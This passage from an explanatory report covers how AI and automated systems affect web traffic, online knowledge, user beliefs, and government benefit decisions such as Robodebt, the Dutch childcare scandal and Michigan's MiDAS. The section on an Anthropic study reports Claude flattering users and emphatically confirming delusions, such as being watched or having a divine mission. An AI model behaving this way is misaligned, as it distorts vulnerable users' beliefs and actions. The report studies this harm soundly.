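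Slower agents could still cause trouble. Thousands of agents that each decide once an hour how to invest people's savings could all sell at the same time. The 2010 flash crash also showed that a program's ability matters less than how its rule interacts with everyone else's. Regulators could test the forecast if trading firms had to record which orders came from AI agents and which model each agent used. They could then check, before any crash, whether those orders cluster more than human ones do in ordinary weeks.

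## Records of what AI use does to websites, knowledge and users

People leave records when they search the web, ask a question on a forum or talk to a chatbot, much as traders do when they place orders. Researchers have used these records to test a suspected feedback loop between AI and the public websites it learned from. The loop has four links:

1. AI systems answer questions with material from public sites, such as Wikipedia and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.
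2. People who already have an answer stop visiting those sites.
3. Contributors leave, or new ones never arrive, because fewer people read their work or ask for their help.
4. Later AI models have less fresh human writing to learn from, so their answers get worse or go out of date.

The first link is how these products work. The others need evidence, and it gets thinner further round the loop.

### Clicks that stop at the search page

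In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the ordinary search results. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced a summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

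The two kinds of search differ, however, because Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and for questions, some of which need only a short answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but they don't claim that the summaries caused it. They collected the results pages in April, so some may not match what people saw in March.

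*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed Google's AI summaries for some of them, chosen at random. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary results, and people who couldn't made 0.61. Summaries therefore cut these clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in a revision of the paper that PPC Land, a trade publication, dates to June 2026. Google produced summaries for 42% of searches, so outside sites lost roughly ten visits per 100 searches (0.42 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 0.10).

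Agarwal and Sen found in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* that people searched just as often without the summaries and were just as satisfied. Clicks on adverts did not change either. The remaining visits to outside sites did not last longer, so they did not make up for the lost visits. The participants were fairly active users of one desktop browser, and people searching on phones may behave differently.

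Publishers' records show larger losses, but the causes are less clear. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, reported that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025. November 2024 included an American presidential election, when people look for more news than usual. Some readers had also moved to chatbots and video. Google said in August 2025 that the total number of clicks it sends to websites was roughly stable. Both reports could be true if clicks moved from news sites to other sites.

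Individual publishers can do little about this. If one withholds its articles from the summaries, Google can usually summarise a competitor's. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Google does not publish the criteria for when a summary appears, so publishers also can't predict which of their articles summaries will displace.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of search-engine visits to each article in several of its larger language editions, omitting counts below 10. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses these counts to compare about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany until 2025, so the German articles suggest how search traffic to the English ones would have changed without AI Overviews.

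| | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly search visits, English article | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| Average monthly search visits, German article | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones 89.2%, so English traffic ended up about 5.5% lower than if it had followed the German trend (84.3 / 89.2 = 0.945). A comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. Together, the estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month.

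Most of the fall in English visits therefore had other causes, such as the time of year, that also affected German articles. But only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, so if the whole effect came from them, American search visits fell by roughly 13%. The estimate also depends on the comparison used, and Japanese articles gave 16.5% over a shorter period. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

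Wikipedia's total readership is harder to measure. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, said that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. The Foundation attributed the fall to generative AI and social media (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). It found the fall when it revised its bot detection, after unusually heavy traffic from Brazil that had looked human. Wikimedia attributes 35% of page views to bots, so a modest error in sorting bots from people could create or hide a fall of 8%.

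### Whether contributors leave

*Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, describes how readers become editors when they notice a mistake in an article and click "edit". New registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, a 36% drop. But that period includes several years before ChatGPT, and Henner mainly blames a generation that scrolls instead of searching, calling AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Edits rose by 37%, and Henner says the articles have never been better. The worry is that fewer people are doing more of the work, so each one who quits is harder to replace.

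The best evidence that editors need readers comes from China's block of Wikipedia in October 2005. Chinese-speaking editors outside the mainland could still write, but they lost much of their audience. In 2011 the economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that these editors' contributions fell by about 43% on average. A 5% loss of search visits is far smaller, and nobody has shown that it reduces editing. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure editing, but they cite a 2026 study in which AI Overviews increased the number of comments on Reddit, a discussion site that the summaries often link to. The third link can therefore run in reverse, with summaries increasing contributions where they send people to a discussion they want to join.

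Stack Overflow gives stronger evidence, because a question posted there is itself a contribution. According to the site's public data, users asked roughly 108,000 questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. The number of questions had been falling since it peaked at about 200,000 a month in 2014, and many users complained of unfriendly moderators. To separate ChatGPT's effect from this earlier decline, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow in a 2024 study with Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these forums within six months of ChatGPT's release.

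Chat assistants can't explain every loss. Questions on a sister site about the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but many of its experts had left before chat assistants arrived. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) found that the most experienced users' share of accepted answers dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied which questions disappeared from Stack Overflow, using an AI classifier to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The share of basic questions fell mainly in subjects that the site already covered thoroughly, where an AI model has plenty to learn from. The same analysis of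 data from 2019 to 2022 showed no such difference between subjects.

Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while harder knowledge persists. Their percentages, however, are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. Hard questions have declined more slowly than easy ones, but most of their monthly volume has still gone. Most of the analysis covers questions about the programming language Python. If the same shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,000.

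The forum's decline has not yet made AI worse at programming. Models became much better over the same three years, and they can learn by running code and checking whether it works. AI companies also see the questions that programmers used to post in public. The knowledge may therefore mostly be moving from a site anyone could read into the private records of a few companies, rather than disappearing. This would hurt people who learn from other people's questions, and any new AI developer without millions of users. It would also be hard to reverse, because a forum needs both people who ask and people who answer.

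### How much of the web AI now writes

Training data can also get worse because AI-written text is crowding out human text, which is the concern behind model collapse. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English articles from a large public archive of web pages. By November 2024, about half of new articles were mostly AI-written, and the share then levelled off. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. It found some AI-written text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% were purely AI-written. The results differ largely because most pages now mix human and AI text, so the share depends on how much AI text a page must contain to be counted.

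Detectors make mistakes in both directions. Graphite's labelled 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and missed 0.6% of articles that the researchers had generated with GPT-4o. If *p* is the true share, the detector should report

0.994 × *p* + 0.042 × (1 − *p*)

A reported 50% then means a true share of about 48%. But the error rates come from easy cases, where the text was written entirely by a person or entirely by one known model. The detector's error rate is unknown for human drafts polished by AI and for the output of newer models. The archive also misses many sites that block automated visitors, including large news publishers, so the human share of the whole web is probably higher than in Graphite's sample.

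Graphite found that 86% of the articles appearing in Google's results were human-written. Many AI articles are on sites with hardly any visitors. This protects readers more than it protects training data, because crawlers can collect pages that no person opens, although AI companies filter what they collect. In 2024, Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff estimated that AI had written at least part of about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles.

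The same gap is clearer in music, because streaming services count both uploads and plays. In October 2026 Deezer announced, in "AI music toggle lets users filter content", that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 10,000 in January 2025. On peak days they made up more than half of all uploads. But they accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, typically bots playing tracks to collect royalties. If 85% were still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

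So AI tracks did not come to dominate listening, even though their supply rose ninefold. This is partly because Deezer labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the figures can't show how much people would listen to them if the service promoted them. The figures do show that a company can weaken a harmful loop through its choice of what to recommend, if it can recognise AI material and wants to limit its spread. Deezer has more reason to do this than a site that earns money from every page view, because fraudulent plays divert royalties from musicians.

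### The lock-in hypothesis

AI could also narrow what people believe, even if their favourite websites survive. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model learns people's beliefs, repeats them with authority, and then learns them again in a stronger form. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

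Their mathematical model has *N* members, one AI assistant and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every person makes a new measurement with some random error and combines it with earlier measurements and the assistant's latest estimate. The assistant bases its estimate on what the people believe. All members give more weight to confident estimates but discount them by a trust factor, which is λ₁ for the assistant's trust in each person and λ₂ for each person's trust in the assistant.

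The error in this process is double counting. A person's belief enters the assistant's estimate and comes back, and the person then treats it as independent confirmation. Each trip round the loop multiplies this recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

This is the gain of the loop. If it is 1 or less, everyone eventually learns the true number. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of whatever the early measurements suggested, and no later evidence can change that belief. With 100 people, the gain reaches 1 when both trust factors are only 0.1.

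Qiu and colleagues prove only that the group will not settle on exactly the true number, though they call this result a false belief. Their equations give every user's early measurements equal weight, so independent errors largely cancel out. With 100 users, the final belief would typically be off by about a tenth of one person's usual error, or less. This error is serious only if users share a bias from the start, as people often do about politics or religion. The greater danger is that the group becomes certain and stops responding to evidence, so it can't notice when the facts change.

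The researchers then simulated the process in text, using 100 copies of a small LLM, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The opinions covered four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read and summarised all their opinions. On every subject the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale where 0 and 1 were opposite extremes. This shows how a summary of popular opinion can turn into a consensus. But the researchers told the agents to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, and copies of one model agree more easily than people do.

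Qiu and colleagues studied real conversations in WildChat, a public collection from a website that offered access to ChatGPT's models. The collection covers about a year and has 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users. The researchers extracted more than 5 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then scored how far apart the concepts in users' messages were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). They focused on concepts about morality, politics and religion.

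If the loop exists, diversity should start falling faster, or rising more slowly, when a new model version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. Most other causes change gradually, so a sudden bend at the date of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, the results for all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

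Qiu and colleagues call this partial support, for several reasons. Over the whole year, the diversity of values fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Results for one of the three version changes depended on how they measured diversity. They could not rule out other events at around the same time, and they say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. A loss of diversity is also much weaker than lock-in, which requires the loss to persist.

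The logs are also not enough to confirm the feedback loop, because they contain what users typed but not what the new models learned from. Users might have changed their messages only because the new version answered in a different style or was better at other tasks. Diversity would then fall when the version changed, even if no user's beliefs had entered the training data. An AI company could test this by keeping randomly chosen users on the old version for longer.

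### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for harm to individual users in 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. Neither losing a skill nor taking advice counts by itself.

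A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. An AI model rated each conversation, and software grouped similar cases so that the researchers did not have to read people's messages. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed a delusion, or a user handed over moral judgements or many personal decisions. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary:

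| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 would be about 76,000 severe cases daily. Rating errors can also greatly distort rates this low. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is good accuracy for common cases. But if it wrongly rated just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases in the first row would be errors. Sharma and colleagues say the figures are not precise.

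The most common way Claude could distort beliefs was by flattering users rather than inventing falsehoods. Users described being watched or having a divine mission, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and they built on its answer. These real conversations resemble the hypothetical case from Li and colleagues in which an assistant keeps endorsing the same story. A few transcripts also contained signs of actual harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,000, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,500, a user appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice.

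Users gave more approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to others. People who had acted on a false belief still rated the conversations highly, while those who showed regret rated them poorly. User approval is therefore a bad proxy objective for advice, because it is highest before the consequences arrive and stays high if the user never notices them. Sharma and colleagues separately tested a model that scores possible answers during Claude's training, and found that it did not noticeably favour disempowering answers but did not discourage them either.

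To measure the trend over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The share also rose within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the increase. Claude may have changed, since new versions came out in May. People may also have become more willing to confide in it. Or users may have sent less feedback about simple mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart.

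The records lack a comparison, so even better classifiers couldn't show whether talking to Claude caused harm. Logs record what a person said to Claude, but not what the same person would have believed or done after talking to a friend, searching the web or brooding alone. About 1 conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, but some of these users may have turned to a chatbot because they were already in crisis. The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a few people account for most of the severe cases or whether anyone gets worse over months. Random assignment could help show whether AI use causes harm, and following consenting users over time could help show whether harm builds up.

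Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The new study proposes a way that harm to individuals could become harm to society. Before AI replaces workers entirely, people who use AI assistants will compete with people who don't. If the assisted workers are faster but their output reflects their values less faithfully, competition will spread that output anyway. More and more economic and cultural work would then drift away from what people want, even though people would still be doing it.

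The Claude records so far give this route little direct support. Potential disempowerment was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, but below 1% in software development, the largest category of use. The experiment in which policy analysts mostly followed an AI agent's choice of method is a closer test because it concerned professional work, but nobody checked whether the analysts' recommendations still matched their values.

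## Official inquiries into automated decisions by governments

Official inquiries can trace an automated decision from the formula to its effect on a person's finances. In Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, authorities used software that was crude by the standards of 2026 to look for people who had received too much public money, and they falsely accused tens of thousands or more.

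### Robodebt in Australia

Under the scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients reported every fortnight with the annual pay that employers reported to the tax office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread the annual pay evenly over the fortnights of the year and checked whether this average was higher than the income the person had reported. If it was, the department asked the person to explain. Anyone who couldn't disprove the average received a demand for repayment.

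Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims a benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| While she is on benefit | Using real income | Using averaged income |
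|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

A 10% penalty, which the department often added, would raise the bill to A$6,435. She owes nothing, even though every figure in the calculation was correct. The law ties benefit to actual fortnightly income so that people get help when they earn little. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report on the scheme, explains that averaging gives the right answer only for someone with steady pay, which is unusual among students and people without full-time work.

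The department had compared the same records for years, but by hand. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, described the change in an overview reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment, and ask employers for details if the recipient couldn't settle the matter. By late 2016 Robodebt was sending 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

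In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that the software would use averages for most of the rest. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts that came from averaging. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, which made it hard for recipients to challenge. The Royal Commission found that many people in a better position to challenge it had raised the problem.

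| When | Who raised the problem | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might conflict with the law. | Officials left averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet, which said that no new law was necessary. |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and the national council for welfare charities described false debts. | Officials paused the scheme for improvements, and ministers attacked the critics. |
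| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was legal. | Officials gave a misleading account, and the Ombudsman cleared the scheme in April. |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned. | The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and carried on averaging. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm wrote in a draft that averaging was not permissible. | Officials left the advice in draft and did not act on it. |
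| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averages alone could not establish a debt. | The government stopped relying on them alone in November. |

The government asked for that last opinion because a recipient had sued. In a second lawsuit, the Federal Court declared that averages alone could not establish a debt. By then the scheme had run for about four years. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, so about four in five came after the press had exposed the fault. *Accountability and justice* puts the false debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. Some people went hungry, and some died by suicide.

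The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the unpaid debts. Victims also shared A$112 million from a first settlement, but their lawyers challenged it after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered to claim, an average of A$3,800 each before any commission for the company that funded the lawsuit.

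For people affected by Robodebt, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed fixed sums of A$350 to A$1,750, or an individual assessment with a limit of A$50,000 for personal injury. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed ones in mid-2028, more than eight years after the income averaging stopped. SBS News puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, whereas the package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

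### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it scored applications by how likely they were to contain a mistake, using what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model. The model adjusted its own rules as it received more examples. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores without being shown why those scores were high.

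One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found that the tax authority had used this input from March 2016 to October 2018, and called its use unlawful and discriminatory. A later parliamentary inquiry found that officials had also treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Amnesty argued that the model could reinforce itself, because officials checked foreigners more often and the model then learned from those checks. Amnesty based this argument on the system's design and official documents, and did not measure how scores changed over time.

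Most of the financial damage came after an official had opened a file. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the first parliamentary inquiry, describes three practices:

- Under the "all or nothing" approach, one error could cost a parent the whole allowance. Someone who received €10,000 but could not prove a €500 payment towards the childcare bill might have to repay all €10,000.
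- Under the "80/20" approach, officials acted against whole groups of parents while accepting the risk of hitting law-abiding ones.
- Officials accused parents of malice or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments.

Parliament had passed a law with no exception for hardship. Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents, and the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. Ministers repeatedly gave parliament late, incomplete or inaccurate information. Judges upheld the strict reading of the law until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court changed its position and ended the all-or-nothing approach. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

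The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000. For one mother interviewed by the journalist Heikkilä, the ordeal lasted nine years. It began with a tax bill she thought was a mistake, and it contributed to depression and burnout. Authorities also took some victims' children into care. In a letter included in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), the government describes these removals as a second state intervention on top of the wrongful demands for money.

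1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) reports that the government had finished nearly all the main assessments of parents' claims by mid-2026. Compensation for further losses is slower. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling most of these claims settles about 300 a month but needs to settle at least 675 for the government to meet its target of making every offer by the end of 2027. The state may also have to pay more, because a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to a victim's children in a judgment published on 25 November 2026. The ruling prompted parliamentary questions from Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

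### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the two differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest.

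Claimants who sued also alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's wages for a quarter evenly over the weeks of that quarter, so someone who truthfully reported no income for a week without work could appear to have committed fraud. This is the same error as in Robodebt, over a shorter period, and the two governments seem to have made it independently.

Staff could have caught such mistakes, but the agency had cut roughly a third of its workforce. Claimants could appeal within 30 days, though many learned of the accusation only when the state seized their wages or tax refund. The automatic findings continued for 22 months, until August 2015, a few months after claimants sued in federal court.

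The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from that period. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. A person had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could sue the state for damages over violations of their right to a fair process, and the state settled the case for $20 million.

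### Predictive policing in practice

No inquiry on this scale has examined police software, so the evidence comes from journalists, inspectors and a few trials. In 2023 reporters at The Markup, an American news site, checked 23,631 predictions that the company behind PredPol had sent to police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%.

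A low rate alone doesn't prove the software useless, because most streets are quiet during most shifts whichever method the police use. George Mohler and colleagues ran a fairer test, published in 2015, that compared an algorithm with human analysts in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, and in Los Angeles, patrols that followed it reduced crime by about 7%. However, some of the researchers had founded PredPol, and in 2019 the inspector general of the Los Angeles police could not tell from the department's records whether the program worked.

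Los Angeles stopped using PredPol's predictive policing software in 2020, citing the cost. Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing that year, and the company closed at the end of 2023. Chicago abandoned a list of people whom an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in shootings. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had found that people on an early version of the list were no more or less likely than similar people to be shot. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because the police treated it as a list of suspects.

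The Chicago result is consistent with one link in the patrol model's feedback loop, in which police attention creates records that attract more police. Field studies have not shown the whole loop escalating. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler compared days when officers followed the algorithm with days when they followed human analysts, and found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of those arrested. In 2021 reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found that the software disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods. But in places with arrest data, an area's arrest rate was about the same whether or not the software had flagged it that day.

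There are two good reasons the loop might be weak. PredPol relied mainly on crimes that victims report, such as burglary, and left out drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. Officers also ignored many of its predictions. But the trial compared the algorithm with analysts who used much the same crime records, so both could have been biased in the same way. Neither study followed one district through years of retraining, which is when the model predicts the harm would appear.

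### How much of the harm came from automation

A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that dividing a salary by 26 isn't AI. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina blames people for misjudging what the machine could do. The Dutch inquiry of 2020 did not examine the risk profiles, because they were outside its remit, and it still found enough to explain why parents were ruined. On this view, the lesson of all three cases is about bad law and bad management.

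Robodebt's automation removed the people who would have noticed its errors. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. An officer who telephoned the woman's employer would have learned that she had worked for only half the year. Such a call worked as a safeguard against averaging, although nobody had designed it as one. Manual work also limited the damage, because officers could apply a mistaken method to only about 20,000 files a year. Clarke notes that Robodebt automated the inference, the decision and the action that followed, so no person had to agree at any stage.

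This reply is convincing about the scale of Australia's Robodebt scheme but less so about how long it lasted. After January 2017 everyone in charge had reason to know that averaging produced false debts. The scheme survived because officials misled the Ombudsman and held back legal advice. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission didn't refer them for prosecution because a court could not have used their key admissions. Robodebt is therefore a poor example of harm without a culprit. It is also a poor example of a process nobody could stop, since a minister ended the averaging with an announcement.

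Automation explains less of the Dutch case. The model influenced whom officials picked, but they still handled the files, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined anyone they chose. Digitisation also did less obvious harm. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people* (2024) reports the second inquiry's finding that digital services and budget cuts left people with less help to fill in forms, while harsher laws punished their mistakes.

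Michigan offers the clearest comparison, because one agency made decisions with and without human involvement under the same law in the same two years. The error rate was almost twice as high when the computer decided alone. The agency did not assign cases at random, so the difference may partly reflect which cases reached a person. Involving people did not solve the problem, since the agency still wrongly labelled 44% of the accused in those cases as fraudsters.

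### Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Many governments respond to these failures by requiring a person to check the system's output. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that most ask reviewers to do something people are bad at. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests this is partly because people dislike uncertainty and a computer's output seems to remove it. Many officials recognised Robodebt's flaws but did not challenge its results.

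Experiments have had more encouraging results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study real decisions. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and for a time the fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault.

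The Pennsylvania staff could form their own view because they had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the Dutch officials had a score without reasons. A reviewer probably needs independent information, time to use it and the authority to disagree. A rule that only requires a person to be involved does not guarantee any of these.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) also recommended outside checks, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a clear route to appeal, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit them. The government accepted or accepted in principle all 56 recommendations. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government was still planning to develop the framework.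 In September, Kate Chaney MP introduced a bill to create one, complaining in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that it still did not exist.

### A careful attempt in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud model that avoided these mistakes. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in June 2025 after obtaining access to the model and its test results. The city wanted the model, named Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which objected to the whole idea.

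The first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The designers reweighted the cases in the training data, and the gap almost disappeared on test data. In spring 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, with caseworkers still making the decisions. In this trial it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding real problems. The city abandoned the project later that year.

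With so few applications, chance may explain some of the new bias. The lack of any improvement is harder to excuse, because the city had hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Despite good intentions, expert advice and a corrected dataset, the city did not get a model that was fair and useful on new applicants. But it had set a standard that the pilot could fail, and the councillor in charge cancelled the pilot after about three months of live use. Robodebt also had a pilot, but the department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating it.

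## How AI-written submissions strain hiring, science and courts

The agencies in those cases automated their side of an exchange with the public, and LLMs now let the public automate its side too. Anyone can produce a job application, a scientific paper or a court filing in minutes, but the people who judge them read no faster than before.

Employers, journals and judges have never had time to study everything they receive, so they partly rely on visible effort as a sign of quality. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that such a sign is informative only if good candidates can produce it more easily than poor ones. A programmer who understands a job can quickly write a specific letter about it, while one who doesn't has to work harder or send a stock letter. If software writes a specific letter for both, the employer can't use the letters to tell them apart.

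### A reader with ten hours

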